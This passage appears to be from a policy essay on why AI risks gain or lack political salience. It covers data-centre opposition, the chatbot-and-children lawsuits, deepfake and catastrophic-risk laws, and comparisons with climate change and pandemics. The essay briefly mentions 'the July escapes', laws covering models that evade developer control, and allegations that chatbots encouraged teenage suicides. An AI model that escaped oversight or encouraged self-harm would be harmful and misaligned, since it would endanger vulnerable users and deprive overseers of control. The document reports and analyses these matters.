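Asking opponents for their reasons avoids this problem. When Gallup did so in April, half mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Fifteen percent mentioned higher utility bills, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. Gallup also found that 78 percent of people who worried about the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 52 percent of those who did not. The gap was much smaller for worry about the supply and cost of energy, at 73 to 65 percent.

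Many people also resent how developers and officials choose sites. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres as for or against them. Opposing posts outnumbered supportive ones by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments. Resource use made up 42.8 percent of the opposing arguments, while secrecy and disputes over siting made up 34.2 percent. The researchers instructed the model to count any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, money or health as opposed, which partly explains the share for resource use. They gave no such instruction about secrecy, so the large share for secrecy and siting is more striking.

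Wider unease about AI could also be behind the opposition, as Persily argued. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people wondered whether data centres would expand surveillance. When the moderators explained that the buildings help run GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, supports Persily's view with a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treated a proposed data centre as a chance to judge the AI industry.

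Ansolabehere had reached the opposite conclusion, that people judge data centres much as they judge other large projects. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 1 for strong support, data centres scored 0.51 in his survey, between petrochemical plants at 0.37 and car factories at 0.57. Both conclusions may be right for their time, since he collected his data before most of the rise in opposition. By August 2026, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* had a rather different result, as its title suggests. (ITIF is a technology think tank that supports building them.)

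Annenberg's survey is the best check on whether fear of AI caused the rise in opposition to data centres. Local opposition grew by 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which is not a significant change. Growing fear of AI therefore can't explain the growing opposition, though it could be explained by people directing an existing unease about AI at data centres.

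But if people mainly opposed data centres because of such unease, those who were more positive about AI should have opposed them much less. That does not seem to be the case:

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose local data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Groups whose views of AI differed by 25 points differed by only four points in their opposition. The test is indirect, because heavy users may like the technology and still distrust the companies that make it.

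A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, suggests the opposite. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when the proposed data centre came with AI safety rules. But people may welcome any concession. To show that AI was the reason, the pollster would have needed to offer other respondents something unrelated, such as a new school.

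Unease about AI probably made people readier to object, and local costs gave them reasons to cite at a public meeting. They also needed a way to act, and whether they had one depended on local law. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax-funded development districts, which developers also use for data centres. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that a residents' group put the measure on the ballot by collecting about 1,000 signatures, equal to about a quarter of the votes cast.

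Residents of some other towns did not get a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists Independence, Missouri, where a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax breaks for a data centre. In Joplin, also in Missouri, campaigners collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. People in those towns may have been just as angry as people in Port Washington, but no vote was held that could show it.

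Opponents of data centres were often better organised locally than the developers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, all of which passed. When Monterey Park in California voted on a ban in June, nobody ran a formal campaign against it. The developer had already withdrawn and said it would not take part in the ballot campaign, according to Governing. Outside money did arrive in November, but Ruddock judges that political groups favouring data centres achieved little with it.

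### Chatbots and children

Of all AI risks, harm to children from chatbots has the clearest victims. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Raine's father and Garcia both testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month.

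Few people heard about either death until lawsuits made them public months later, so neither was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The lawsuits let the families attribute the deaths to a cause, gave reporters documents to quote and gave legislators witnesses to call. Lawyers and parents therefore helped create the image that moved politicians, much as campaigners at Love Canal made buried chemicals visible.

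Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October. The law applies to companion chatbots, which are designed to meet people's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

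On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, had sponsored it, and technology companies had lobbied against it. Newsom wrote that it could lead to a total ban on children using such products. Both bills had the same victims and grieving parents behind them, so imagery cannot explain why only one became law. AB 1064 more likely failed because it threatened the product itself.

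Public demand probably mattered here, mostly because politicians anticipated it. Few people would choose a governor based on chatbot policy, but politicians don't want to have to explain a no vote to a bereaved mother.

### Sexual deepfakes

The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, also began with a case involving teenagers. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude images of her from ordinary photographs and shared them on Snapchat. The images stayed online for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz introduced the bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, in June 2024. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to take them down within 48 hours of a valid request.

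Vivid imagery helped the bill advance but was not enough to get it through Congress. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. After the Senate passed it again in February 2025, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and in April the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. Berry's story had not changed since December, but Republicans now controlled both chambers and the bill had the support of the president's wife.

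It also had a simple remedy that large companies could accept. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the bill, and platforms already had systems for removing copyrighted material on request. The main opposition came from civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which warned that people could abuse the 48-hour rule to get lawful speech taken down. Their argument was serious, but they had no victim like Berry to illustrate it.

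### Catastrophic risk

Lawmakers have also acted on catastrophic AI risk, which had no victims. California's attempt began with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test for catastrophic dangers and allowed the state to sue them for severe harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Supporters pointed to polls in which most Californians favoured the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He evidently did not expect voters to punish him, and there is little sign that they did.

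Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. Three advocacy groups sponsored it (Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action), and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

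The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The law therefore covers loss of control, although most voters could not describe how it would happen. But the harm must arise from a "single incident", which excludes accumulative risk.

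New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version that Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes got through the legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and signed it that December. The changes removed the ban on release, though developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

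This is close to what Culpepper's theory predicts. Neither law came from mass public demand, experts shaped both, and the industry got the parts it liked least removed. But small non-profit groups, not just business insiders, set much of the agenda, and disagreement among the companies made it easier for governors to sign. The politics were also not entirely quiet, because Leading the Future made Bores the first target of its election spending.

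In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these measures amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims licensing.

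The order came before the July escapes and Coxon's warning, so neither could have prompted it. The public is also unlikely to have shaped the details, since The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Governments can evidently regulate a risk that lacks vivid imagery and that few voters care about.

### What the four cases have in common

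| Harm | Image or victim | Direct cost | Place to act | Organised side | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data centres | A building, but no named victim | Bills, water, noise | Local ballots and councils | Residents' groups | Opponents won 40 of 41 contests |
| Chatbots and children | Named teenagers | Severe, for a few families | Courts and legislatures | Parents and child-safety groups | SB 243, but a veto of the stricter bill |
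| Sexual deepfakes | Named teenagers | Severe, for the people shown | Congress | Victims, the first lady, some platforms | Take It Down Act |
| Catastrophic risk | None | None yet | State capitals and federal agencies | Safety groups and one major developer | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the federal order |

An organised side is the only possible cause that appears clearly in every row, apart from a place to act, which any successful campaign must have had. Four cases cannot establish that organisation was a cause, let alone the most important one, especially since these four stand out because something happened in each. To learn what makes a difference, we would also need to look at harms on which nothing happened. Some of those may have had organised campaigners too, as the failed bill SB 1047 did.

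Comparing two attempts at the same law is somewhat safer, because much else stays the same. In two such comparisons, imagery did not decide the outcome. The Take It Down Act stalled and then passed after the politics changed, although the victims were the same both times. Catastrophic risk legislation in California had no victims in either attempt. It failed and then passed after the proposal changed and gained the support of a major developer.

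Imagery may still affect how strict a law is. A local ban stops a building and violating the Take It Down Act can lead to prison, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents. The harder a harm is to picture, the weaker the law tends to be. But strict laws would also generally cost the industry more for the harms that are harder to picture. A developer can build in another county and a platform can delete an image cheaply, whereas a binding limit on powerful models would threaten a company's main business. These cases therefore can't show whether imagery or cost to the industry explains why some laws are weaker.

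Concern about vivid harms may also have protected laws about less vivid ones. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the move, argued that the freeze could let technology companies continue to exploit children and creative artists. The freeze would also have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so removing it preserved the states' power to regulate loss of control.

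### What politicians thought voters wanted

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to matter much to voters. In the April 2026 survey by Punchbowl News, 6 percent put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues, compared with 9 percent for crime and 14 percent for energy. The 6 percent figure may slightly understate how much staff expected data centres to matter, because staffers thinking of power bills could have chosen energy or the cost of living instead.

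In Pew Research Center's July survey, 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, compared with between 21 and 33 percent on each of the 11 other issues, from crime to the budget deficit. Some of those adults may have known what the parties proposed on AI and disliked it, but many had probably not heard of any proposals.

By autumn, candidates had begun to take clearer positions on data centres. Politico counted 579 advertisements in close races that mentioned them. Almost all were negative, and nearly 80 percent came from Democrats. Nearly half of Americans named Republicans as the party most eager to build data centres, up from 38 percent in January, and 44 percent thought Democrats would stop local projects. The Republican Senate campaign committee warned the industry in August that Jon Husted could lose in Ohio over the issue, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in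 Michigan, supported a pause on construction.

Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who had called him "the face of data centers", and Rogers lost too. Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates utilities in Georgia, where data centres' effect on bills had become a major issue. But Democrats did well overall that year, and Ruddock accepts that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race. Many voters also could not have chosen a candidate for Congress on this basis, since 46 percent of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centres less than two weeks before the election.

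## Climate change as a comparison

Americans have worried about climate change for decades without making it a high political priority. In a Pew Research Center survey from January 2023, 37 percent wanted the president and Congress to make it a top priority, which put it 17th among 21 issues. Many psychologists have blamed this low priority on how hard the danger is to picture or feel. Researchers can test that explanation better for climate change than for AI, because they have long runs of polls and weather records to compare.

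### Learning about a danger from experience or description

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, Weber (2006) argued that people react weakly to global warming because they know it only from description. She argued that feelings such as fear motivate people to protect themselves more than analysis does, and that personal experience produces those feelings more reliably than statistics do. Few Americans had noticed any harm from warming. Climate scientists were more alarmed, partly because some of them had seen its effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands.

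Some of the evidence comes from two experiments in which people chose between a deck of cards that always paid the same amount and a deck that paid varying amounts with the same average. In one experiment they drew as many practice cards as they liked, and in the other they saw pie charts of what each deck contained.

| Sure payment | Gamble | Chose the sure payment after drawing cards | Chose the sure payment after seeing a chart |
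| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 68% | 40% |

In the first row, the rare outcome is a blank card, and most people who had drawn cards took the gamble. In the second row, the rare outcome is a win, and most people who had drawn cards turned the gamble down. In both cases, experience led people to give the rare outcome less weight.

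One reason is that people may never see the rare outcome. After ten draws from the first gamble, about 35 percent of people would not have seen a blank (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Weber puts more emphasis on a second reason, which is that recent draws count for more than old ones. Suppose someone values a deck at $10 after a run of wins, and each new card moves that estimate 30 percent of the way towards the card's value. A blank lowers it to $7. Four more wins raise it to $7.90, $8.53, $8.97 and $9.28, and the gamble again looks better than a sure $9. If people learn about weather in the same way, a flood should alarm them greatly at first and then less and less.

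Weber also compares parents with doctors. A parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine may refuse the vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure but remembers thousands of children who were fine.

These examples do not fit Weber's conclusion well. The people who relied on a description were the ones who gave the rare outcome more weight, so people who have only read about a climate catastrophe, or about losing control of AI, might be expected to fear it too much. Weber accepts that people often overweight small probabilities that are described to them, but points out that they sometimes ignore such probabilities completely, as when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. Weber tentatively suggests that traits such as dread determine which happens.

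Weber thought that people would see gradual warming as familiar and controllable, since someone in Miami can imagine moving to Vancouver. Gradual warming should therefore arouse less dread than losing control of AI.

Delay also seems to matter more for dangers people read about than for dangers they experience. In an experiment, Dutt and Gonzalez compared people who learned about the consequences of climate change from a description with people who learned from experience. The first group made risky choices more often when the consequences were late or small, but timing and size had no such effect on the second group.

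### What people pictured

For *American Risk Perceptions* (2005), Anthony Leiserowitz, a researcher on public opinion about climate change, surveyed 673 American adults by post in 2002 and 2003. He asked for the first thought or image that the words "global warming" brought to mind, then had people rate that image from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Unlike the AI studies described so far, this survey recorded imagery directly.

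Melting glaciers and polar ice were the most common answer. Other common answers were heat in general, damage to nature and the hole in the ozone layer, which is a different problem. Roughly six in ten people named something far away, a general rise in temperature or the wrong problem, and nobody mentioned harm to human health.

People also thought the victims were elsewhere. When Leiserowitz asked which effects of climate change concerned them most, 68 percent chose effects on people around the world or on nature, and 13 percent chose effects on themselves, their family or their community. Some of this sense of distance remains. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 41.5 percent of Americans feared the effects of climate change where they lived, about seven percentage points fewer than feared climate change in general.

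People did have vivid images of global warming, such as collapsing ice shelves, but few Americans live near an ice shelf. This weakens any explanation in which vivid imagery alone makes a risk salient, and it suggests that the imagery has to involve the viewer.

The film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) gave a large audience vivid images of sudden climate change flooding and freezing New York. Leiserowitz surveyed Americans a few weeks after its release and found that 83 percent of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. This may be partly because people who were already worried were more likely to see the film. Only about a tenth of adults saw it, so even if it caused the whole difference, it would have raised national concern by about one percentage point.

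Pictures can also discourage people. In *On the Use of Imagery for Climate Change Engagement* (2013), Saffron O'Neill and colleagues asked people in Australia, Britain and the United States to sort photographs. Photographs of climate damage made the issue seem important but left people feeling they could do little about it, while those of clean energy and insulated houses made them feel more able to act. Coxon's warning prompted a similar complaint from people who felt anxious and did not know what to do.

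People's associations with global warming also changed as the politics did. In *The Rise of Global Warming Skepticism* (2012), Leiserowitz and Nicholas Smith compared four surveys from 2002 to 2010. The share of people whose first association was that global warming was a hoax or not happening rose from under 10 percent to over 20 percent. Political argument may therefore partly shape what comes to mind, so researchers who find that imagery predicts concern cannot assume that the imagery came first.

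### The ozone hole and its shield

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared climate change with the ozone hole, which became a public issue at about the same time. In *Knowledge, Ignorance and the Popular Culture* (2000), he argued that most people have neither the time nor a reason to learn much science, so they understand a scientific danger only when they can relate it to something familiar.

Familiar images helped people understand the threat to the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it, and people could think of it as a shield with a hole that let in deadly rays. They already knew about failing shields from *Star Trek* and video games. The danger was also personal, because more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer, and anyone could respond by wearing a hat or giving up spray cans. Ungar called this a "hot crisis",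 meaning that the risk felt immediate and concrete.

Global warming had no comparable metaphor. A greenhouse is a pleasant place, and a few degrees of warming sounds mild. Some people even applied the image of the ozone hole to warming and concluded that the hole was heating the planet by letting in more sunlight. This confusion helps explain the answers in Leiserowitz's survey.

Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and every country eventually joined. The picture of the ozone hole doesn't explain this agreement very well, because governments had begun to act earlier. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the Antarctic hole, and governments adopted a framework treaty two months before that report. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the talks relied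 on models of global ozone loss and set aside the hole, which scientists could not yet explain. The metaphor of an ozone shield was older than the hole, so it could still have helped create the demand for spray cans without CFCs.

The economics of the two problems were also very different. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits once it expected to sell substitutes. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and no company could replace them within a decade. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared estimates of what the ozone treaty and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases would do for the United States:

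| Treaty | Estimated US benefits | Estimated US costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol (1985 dollars) | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol (1990 dollars) | $12 billion | $325 billion |

By these estimates, the benefits of the ozone treaty were about 170 times its cost to the country, while Kyoto would have cost 27 times its benefits. The Kyoto estimate depends heavily on how economists value distant damage, and a different method would narrow the gap. Even so, a government that ignored public opinion would have had good reason to sign the ozone treaty and hesitate over Kyoto.

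Ungar's comparison therefore explains the public's interest better than it explains the treaty. He was mainly trying to explain public understanding and concern, and the image of a shield and the personal danger remain plausible causes of both. But with only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much the image contributed to the political success.

### Living through extreme weather

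Weber expected the problem to correct itself eventually, because growing personal evidence of warming would be an "extremely effective teacher". Researchers have since looked for that effect by matching survey answers with local weather. This is a stronger test than asking people what they have experienced, because people who worry about climate change may be more likely to remember a heatwave or to blame climate change for it.

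In *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012), Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found that for every three degrees Fahrenheit the past week was warmer than normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. The effect was small and soon wore off. A week 15 degrees above normal would add about five points.

Studies of larger disasters found similar results. *Extreme Weather Events and Climate Change Concern* (2016), by David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor, combined several years of a national election survey with government records of floods, droughts, hurricanes and extreme heat. People who had recently been through more of these events were modestly more concerned about climate change. Events further in the past made no difference, which roughly fits the results of the card experiments. Peter Howe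 and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on the subject in 2019 and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect.

Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied votes rather than concern, comparing how small areas of California voted on climate-related ballot measures before and after wildfires. Support for these measures, which would have cost voters money, rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in areas within five kilometres of a recent fire. The effect faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in strongly Republican ones.

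Few experiences are more vivid than a fire near one's house. Such fires changed how people voted, but only among those living close by, and mostly among those whose party already treated climate change as a serious problem. Republicans who saw the same smoke may have blamed poor forest management or the electricity company, and they could not tell from the sight alone which explanation was right.

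### Cues from politicians

If weather has little effect on national opinion, something else must explain why concern about climate change rises and falls. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), the sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and J. Craig Jenkins tested several possible explanations. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern from 2002 to 2010, and estimated how far it followed extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, the state of the economy, campaigning by advocacy groups, and cues from political elites, such as statements and votes in Congress.

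Cues from political elites and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern about climate change. Concern rose when Democrats in Congress spoke up for action and fell when Republicans voted against environmental bills. Media coverage also affected concern, but it largely followed what politicians did and how the economy was doing. Scientific information had a minimal effect, and extreme weather had none.

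In *The Great Divide* (2017), Carmichael, Brulle and Joanna Huxster extended the analysis to 2014 and analyzed Democrats and Republicans separately. New scientific reports raised concern among Democrats but not Republicans, and extreme weather didn't raise concern in either group. When liberal media covered climate change more, Republicans became less concerned.

These studies have limits. Nine years contain only 36 quarters, which makes it hard to separate six causes that often change together. The recession, for example, began shortly before Republican politicians hardened their opposition. Politicians also watch the polls, so some of the influence may run from the public to Congress. A national average can also hide strong local reactions, which would reconcile Brulle and colleagues' result on weather with the small effects others found near particular disasters.

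The finding on parties has more support than the finding on the economy. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) followed the same individuals through the recession and found little sign that people in harder-hit places lost interest in climate change. The decline in interest more closely matched changes in political cues. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news coverage contained far more messages from Democratic leaders than from Republican sceptics, and argued that Republican voters turned against the issue largely because they associated it with Democrats.

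The imagery explanation does not easily account for this. Pictures of melting ice became more common over these years, and weather events led to new ones, yet concern depended more on who was talking about the problem than on imagery.

### The finite pool of worry

A new worry may also reduce an old one. Weber calls this the "finite pool of worry", and the original evidence on climate comes from farmers in Argentina. While planning a season's planting, they rated their worry about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices on a scale from 0 to 10. They then repeated the exercise with a forecast of bad weather. Their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed.

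The farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 without the forecast and −0.47 with it. Generally anxious people would normally score high on both. But the farmers rated all four risks together for one decision about one farm, so they may have used the scale to compare the risks.

Covid provided a much larger test of the idea that worry is finite, which predicts that a pandemic would reduce worry about the climate. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign of a decline. The respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than covid. In the United States, surveys by Yale and George Mason universities found 66 percent of people at least somewhat worried about global warming in both November 2019 and April 2020.

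Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether people have a limited amount of attention and a limited amount of worry in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. As people paid more attention to covid, they paid less to climate change. But people who became more worried about covid did not become less worried about the climate, and the two worries tended to rise together. This was evidence against Weber's own earlier idea that worry is limited.

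The evidence is mixed. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022) found that people posted fewer tweets about climate change on days with more covid cases or deaths, which fits limited attention. The tweets they did post also expressed less fear and anger, which seems to fit limited worry better. Surveys probably measure worry better than tweets do, because people who stop tweeting about a subject may still worry about it.

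The pattern in the AI polls would arise if people had limited attention but no limit on how much they could worry. Ruth, the Ohio bus driver, can become more worried about prices, war and AI in the same month, but in Wlezien's model she can give one issue more weight only by giving others less. Hoes and Gilardi's results also fit this explanation, since reading headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms.

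Weber warned of another limit, the "single action bias". People who worry about a danger tend to do one thing about it and then relax, even when several measures would protect them better. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to buy crop insurance (−0.47), though they may have been unable to afford all three. If the bias is real, people in a town that has voted down a data centre, or in a state that has passed one law on chatbots, may feel that they have dealt with AI.

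### AI and climate change among Americans' fears

AI appeared to overtake climate change among Americans' fears in 2026. Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much they fear each item on a long list. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that the fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and the fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both above climate change.

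The rise looks less dramatic when compared with the previous year's figures. The figures below show the percentage of people who were afraid or very afraid. The 2025 figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low*, and the 2026 figures come from the Japanese website カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026).

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
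| Corrupt government officials | 69.1 | 61.1 |
| Another world war involving the US | 55.3 | 58.0 |
| AI harming the political process | – | 51.9 |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| AI hurting the economy | – | 49.7 |
| Biological warfare | 52.3 | 48.2 |
| Terrorist attack | 49.9 | 47.3 |

Most of the older fears in the table declined, which made it easier for AI to rank highly. A score of 51.9 percent ranked third in 2026 but would have ranked 13th in 2025.

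The comparison with climate change also depends on which AI fear is measured. In 2025, 49.2 percent of respondents feared AI replacing people at work and 48.8 percent feared climate change, a gap well within the survey's margin of error. In 2026, according to Marketplace, the fear of AI replacing workers ranked just below climate change. The AI fears that ranked far above climate change were about politics and the economy.

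Headlines have emphasized small differences in how fears rank. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, reported that Americans feared AI more than a loved one's illness, by 51.9 to 51.8 percent. That gap is far smaller than the usual margin of error of 3.5 to 4 points given in Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* Tangermann also cautioned readers against taking the exact ranking too seriously.

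The survey measured concern, not salience. The 1,221 respondents could say they were very afraid of every item, and they did not have to choose between AI and climate change. They also answered in April 2026, before the July escapes and Coxon's resignation. The high-ranking questions were about politics and the economy, so they provide little evidence about concern over loss of control.

Slightly more people feared "AI harming the political process" than a terrorist attack, even though the AI risk brings no particular scene to mind. A terrorist attack is one of the easiest dangers to picture, and Americans have seen real ones on television.

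### Where AI resembles climate change

| | Climate change | Loss of control of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Real, but mostly of distant places | Invented, mostly from films |
| Delay | Decades until the worst harm | A few years, according to some warnings |
| Experience | Growing, through heat, fires and floods | Mostly of useful chatbots |
| Party division | Very wide | Moderate |
| Organised opponents | Fossil fuel companies and their allies | Parts of the AI industry |
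| Measured harm | Decades of it | Very little |

Experience may reduce concern about AI more than it reduces concern about climate change. Like Weber's doctor, someone who uses a chatbot every day has hundreds of memories of nothing going wrong. In the Chapman survey, 46 percent of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 percent of those who never used it. It is unclear whether using AI reduces fear, since people who fear AI may avoid it. But if familiarity does reduce fear, AI companies are making a huge number of people less afraid, even though harmless use of today's models is weak evidence that more capable ones will be safe.

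AI most resembles an earlier stage of climate change in how it divides the parties. In *A Widening Gap* (2008), Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed that in 1997 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008 the share who said so was 34 percentage points higher among Democrats. On AI, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. That gap is already large, but voters do not clearly prefer either party on the issue. In a Fox News poll (2026), 51 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans. Majorities of both parties also think the government has done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about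 AI’s Impact*.

The climate studies suggest that AI could quickly become a partisan issue. AI can decide votes only if the parties differ on it, but if Democratic leaders make it their issue, Republican voters may become less concerned, as Merkley and Stecula think they did about climate change. A campaign could therefore raise the political salience of AI but lose the broad agreement that makes laws easier to pass.

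Organised opponents had decades to influence climate policy. In *The Climate Lobby* (2018), Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on lobbying Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups by about ten to one. Parts of the AI industry can also spend heavily, as Leading the Future's $100 million shows, but AI companies do not all want the same rules. Anthropic, for example, supported SB 53.

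The oil and AI industries have also talked about their own risks in opposite ways. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that Exxon's scientists had predicted warming accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain it was. Leaders and researchers at AI companies have told the public that their products might kill everyone. Evidence from climate change suggests that such warnings should raise concern, because people respond to cues from those in authority. The effect on salience may be smaller, though, because many listeners distrust the companies or dismiss the warnings as marketing.

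AI looks more like CFCs in its number of producers. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so governments would have few firms to regulate. But while DuPont could replace CFCs with another product for the same customers, an AI company that agreed not to build a more powerful system would have no substitute to sell unless it found a way to make that system controllable.

The clearest difference between climate change and the risk of people losing control of AI is that harm from climate change has been measured. Scientists have recorded rising temperatures for more than a century and can estimate the deaths that result. Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), for example, attributed 37 percent of heat-related deaths in the warm season to human-caused warming, using data from 732 places in 43 countries between 1991 and 2018. A politician who doubts climate change is arguing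 against those records, but the claim that people will lose control of AI is a forecast, which someone may have good reasons to doubt.

Opinion about climate change stayed divided even as the evidence accumulated, so better evidence about AI might not settle the argument about its risks either. Climate scientists could wait for more data and correct their models, but the first clear measurement of harm from a decisive AI catastrophe might come too late to use. Accumulative AI risk is closer to climate change, because researchers could track its parts over the years if they first agreed on which disruptions to count and how to combine them.

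## Pandemics and antibiotic resistance as comparisons

Covid gave pandemics the images, places and victims that loss of control of AI lacks. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, puts Covid's toll at 15 to 35 million excess deaths. Pandemics still lack lasting salience, which suggests that a disaster is not enough to create it. Antibiotic resistance, by contrast, has never had a single event that everyone remembers, though researchers link it to millions of deaths every year.

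### Panic and neglect

Experts warned of a pandemic for years before covid. In 2015 Bill Gates told a TED audience that a virus was more likely than a war to kill over ten million people in the next few decades. In September 2019, about three months before the first known covid cases, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

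Governments usually spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest afterwards, a cycle health economists call "panic and neglect". SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 but cost the world economy more than $52 billion, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing*. After SARS and a scare over bird flu, Congress approved about $6 billion to prepare for pandemic flu, but it did not sustain the funding. The United States handed out tens of millions of masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 swine flu pandemic and never fully replaced them, and federal grants for hospital preparedness fell by almost half between 2004 and 2020.

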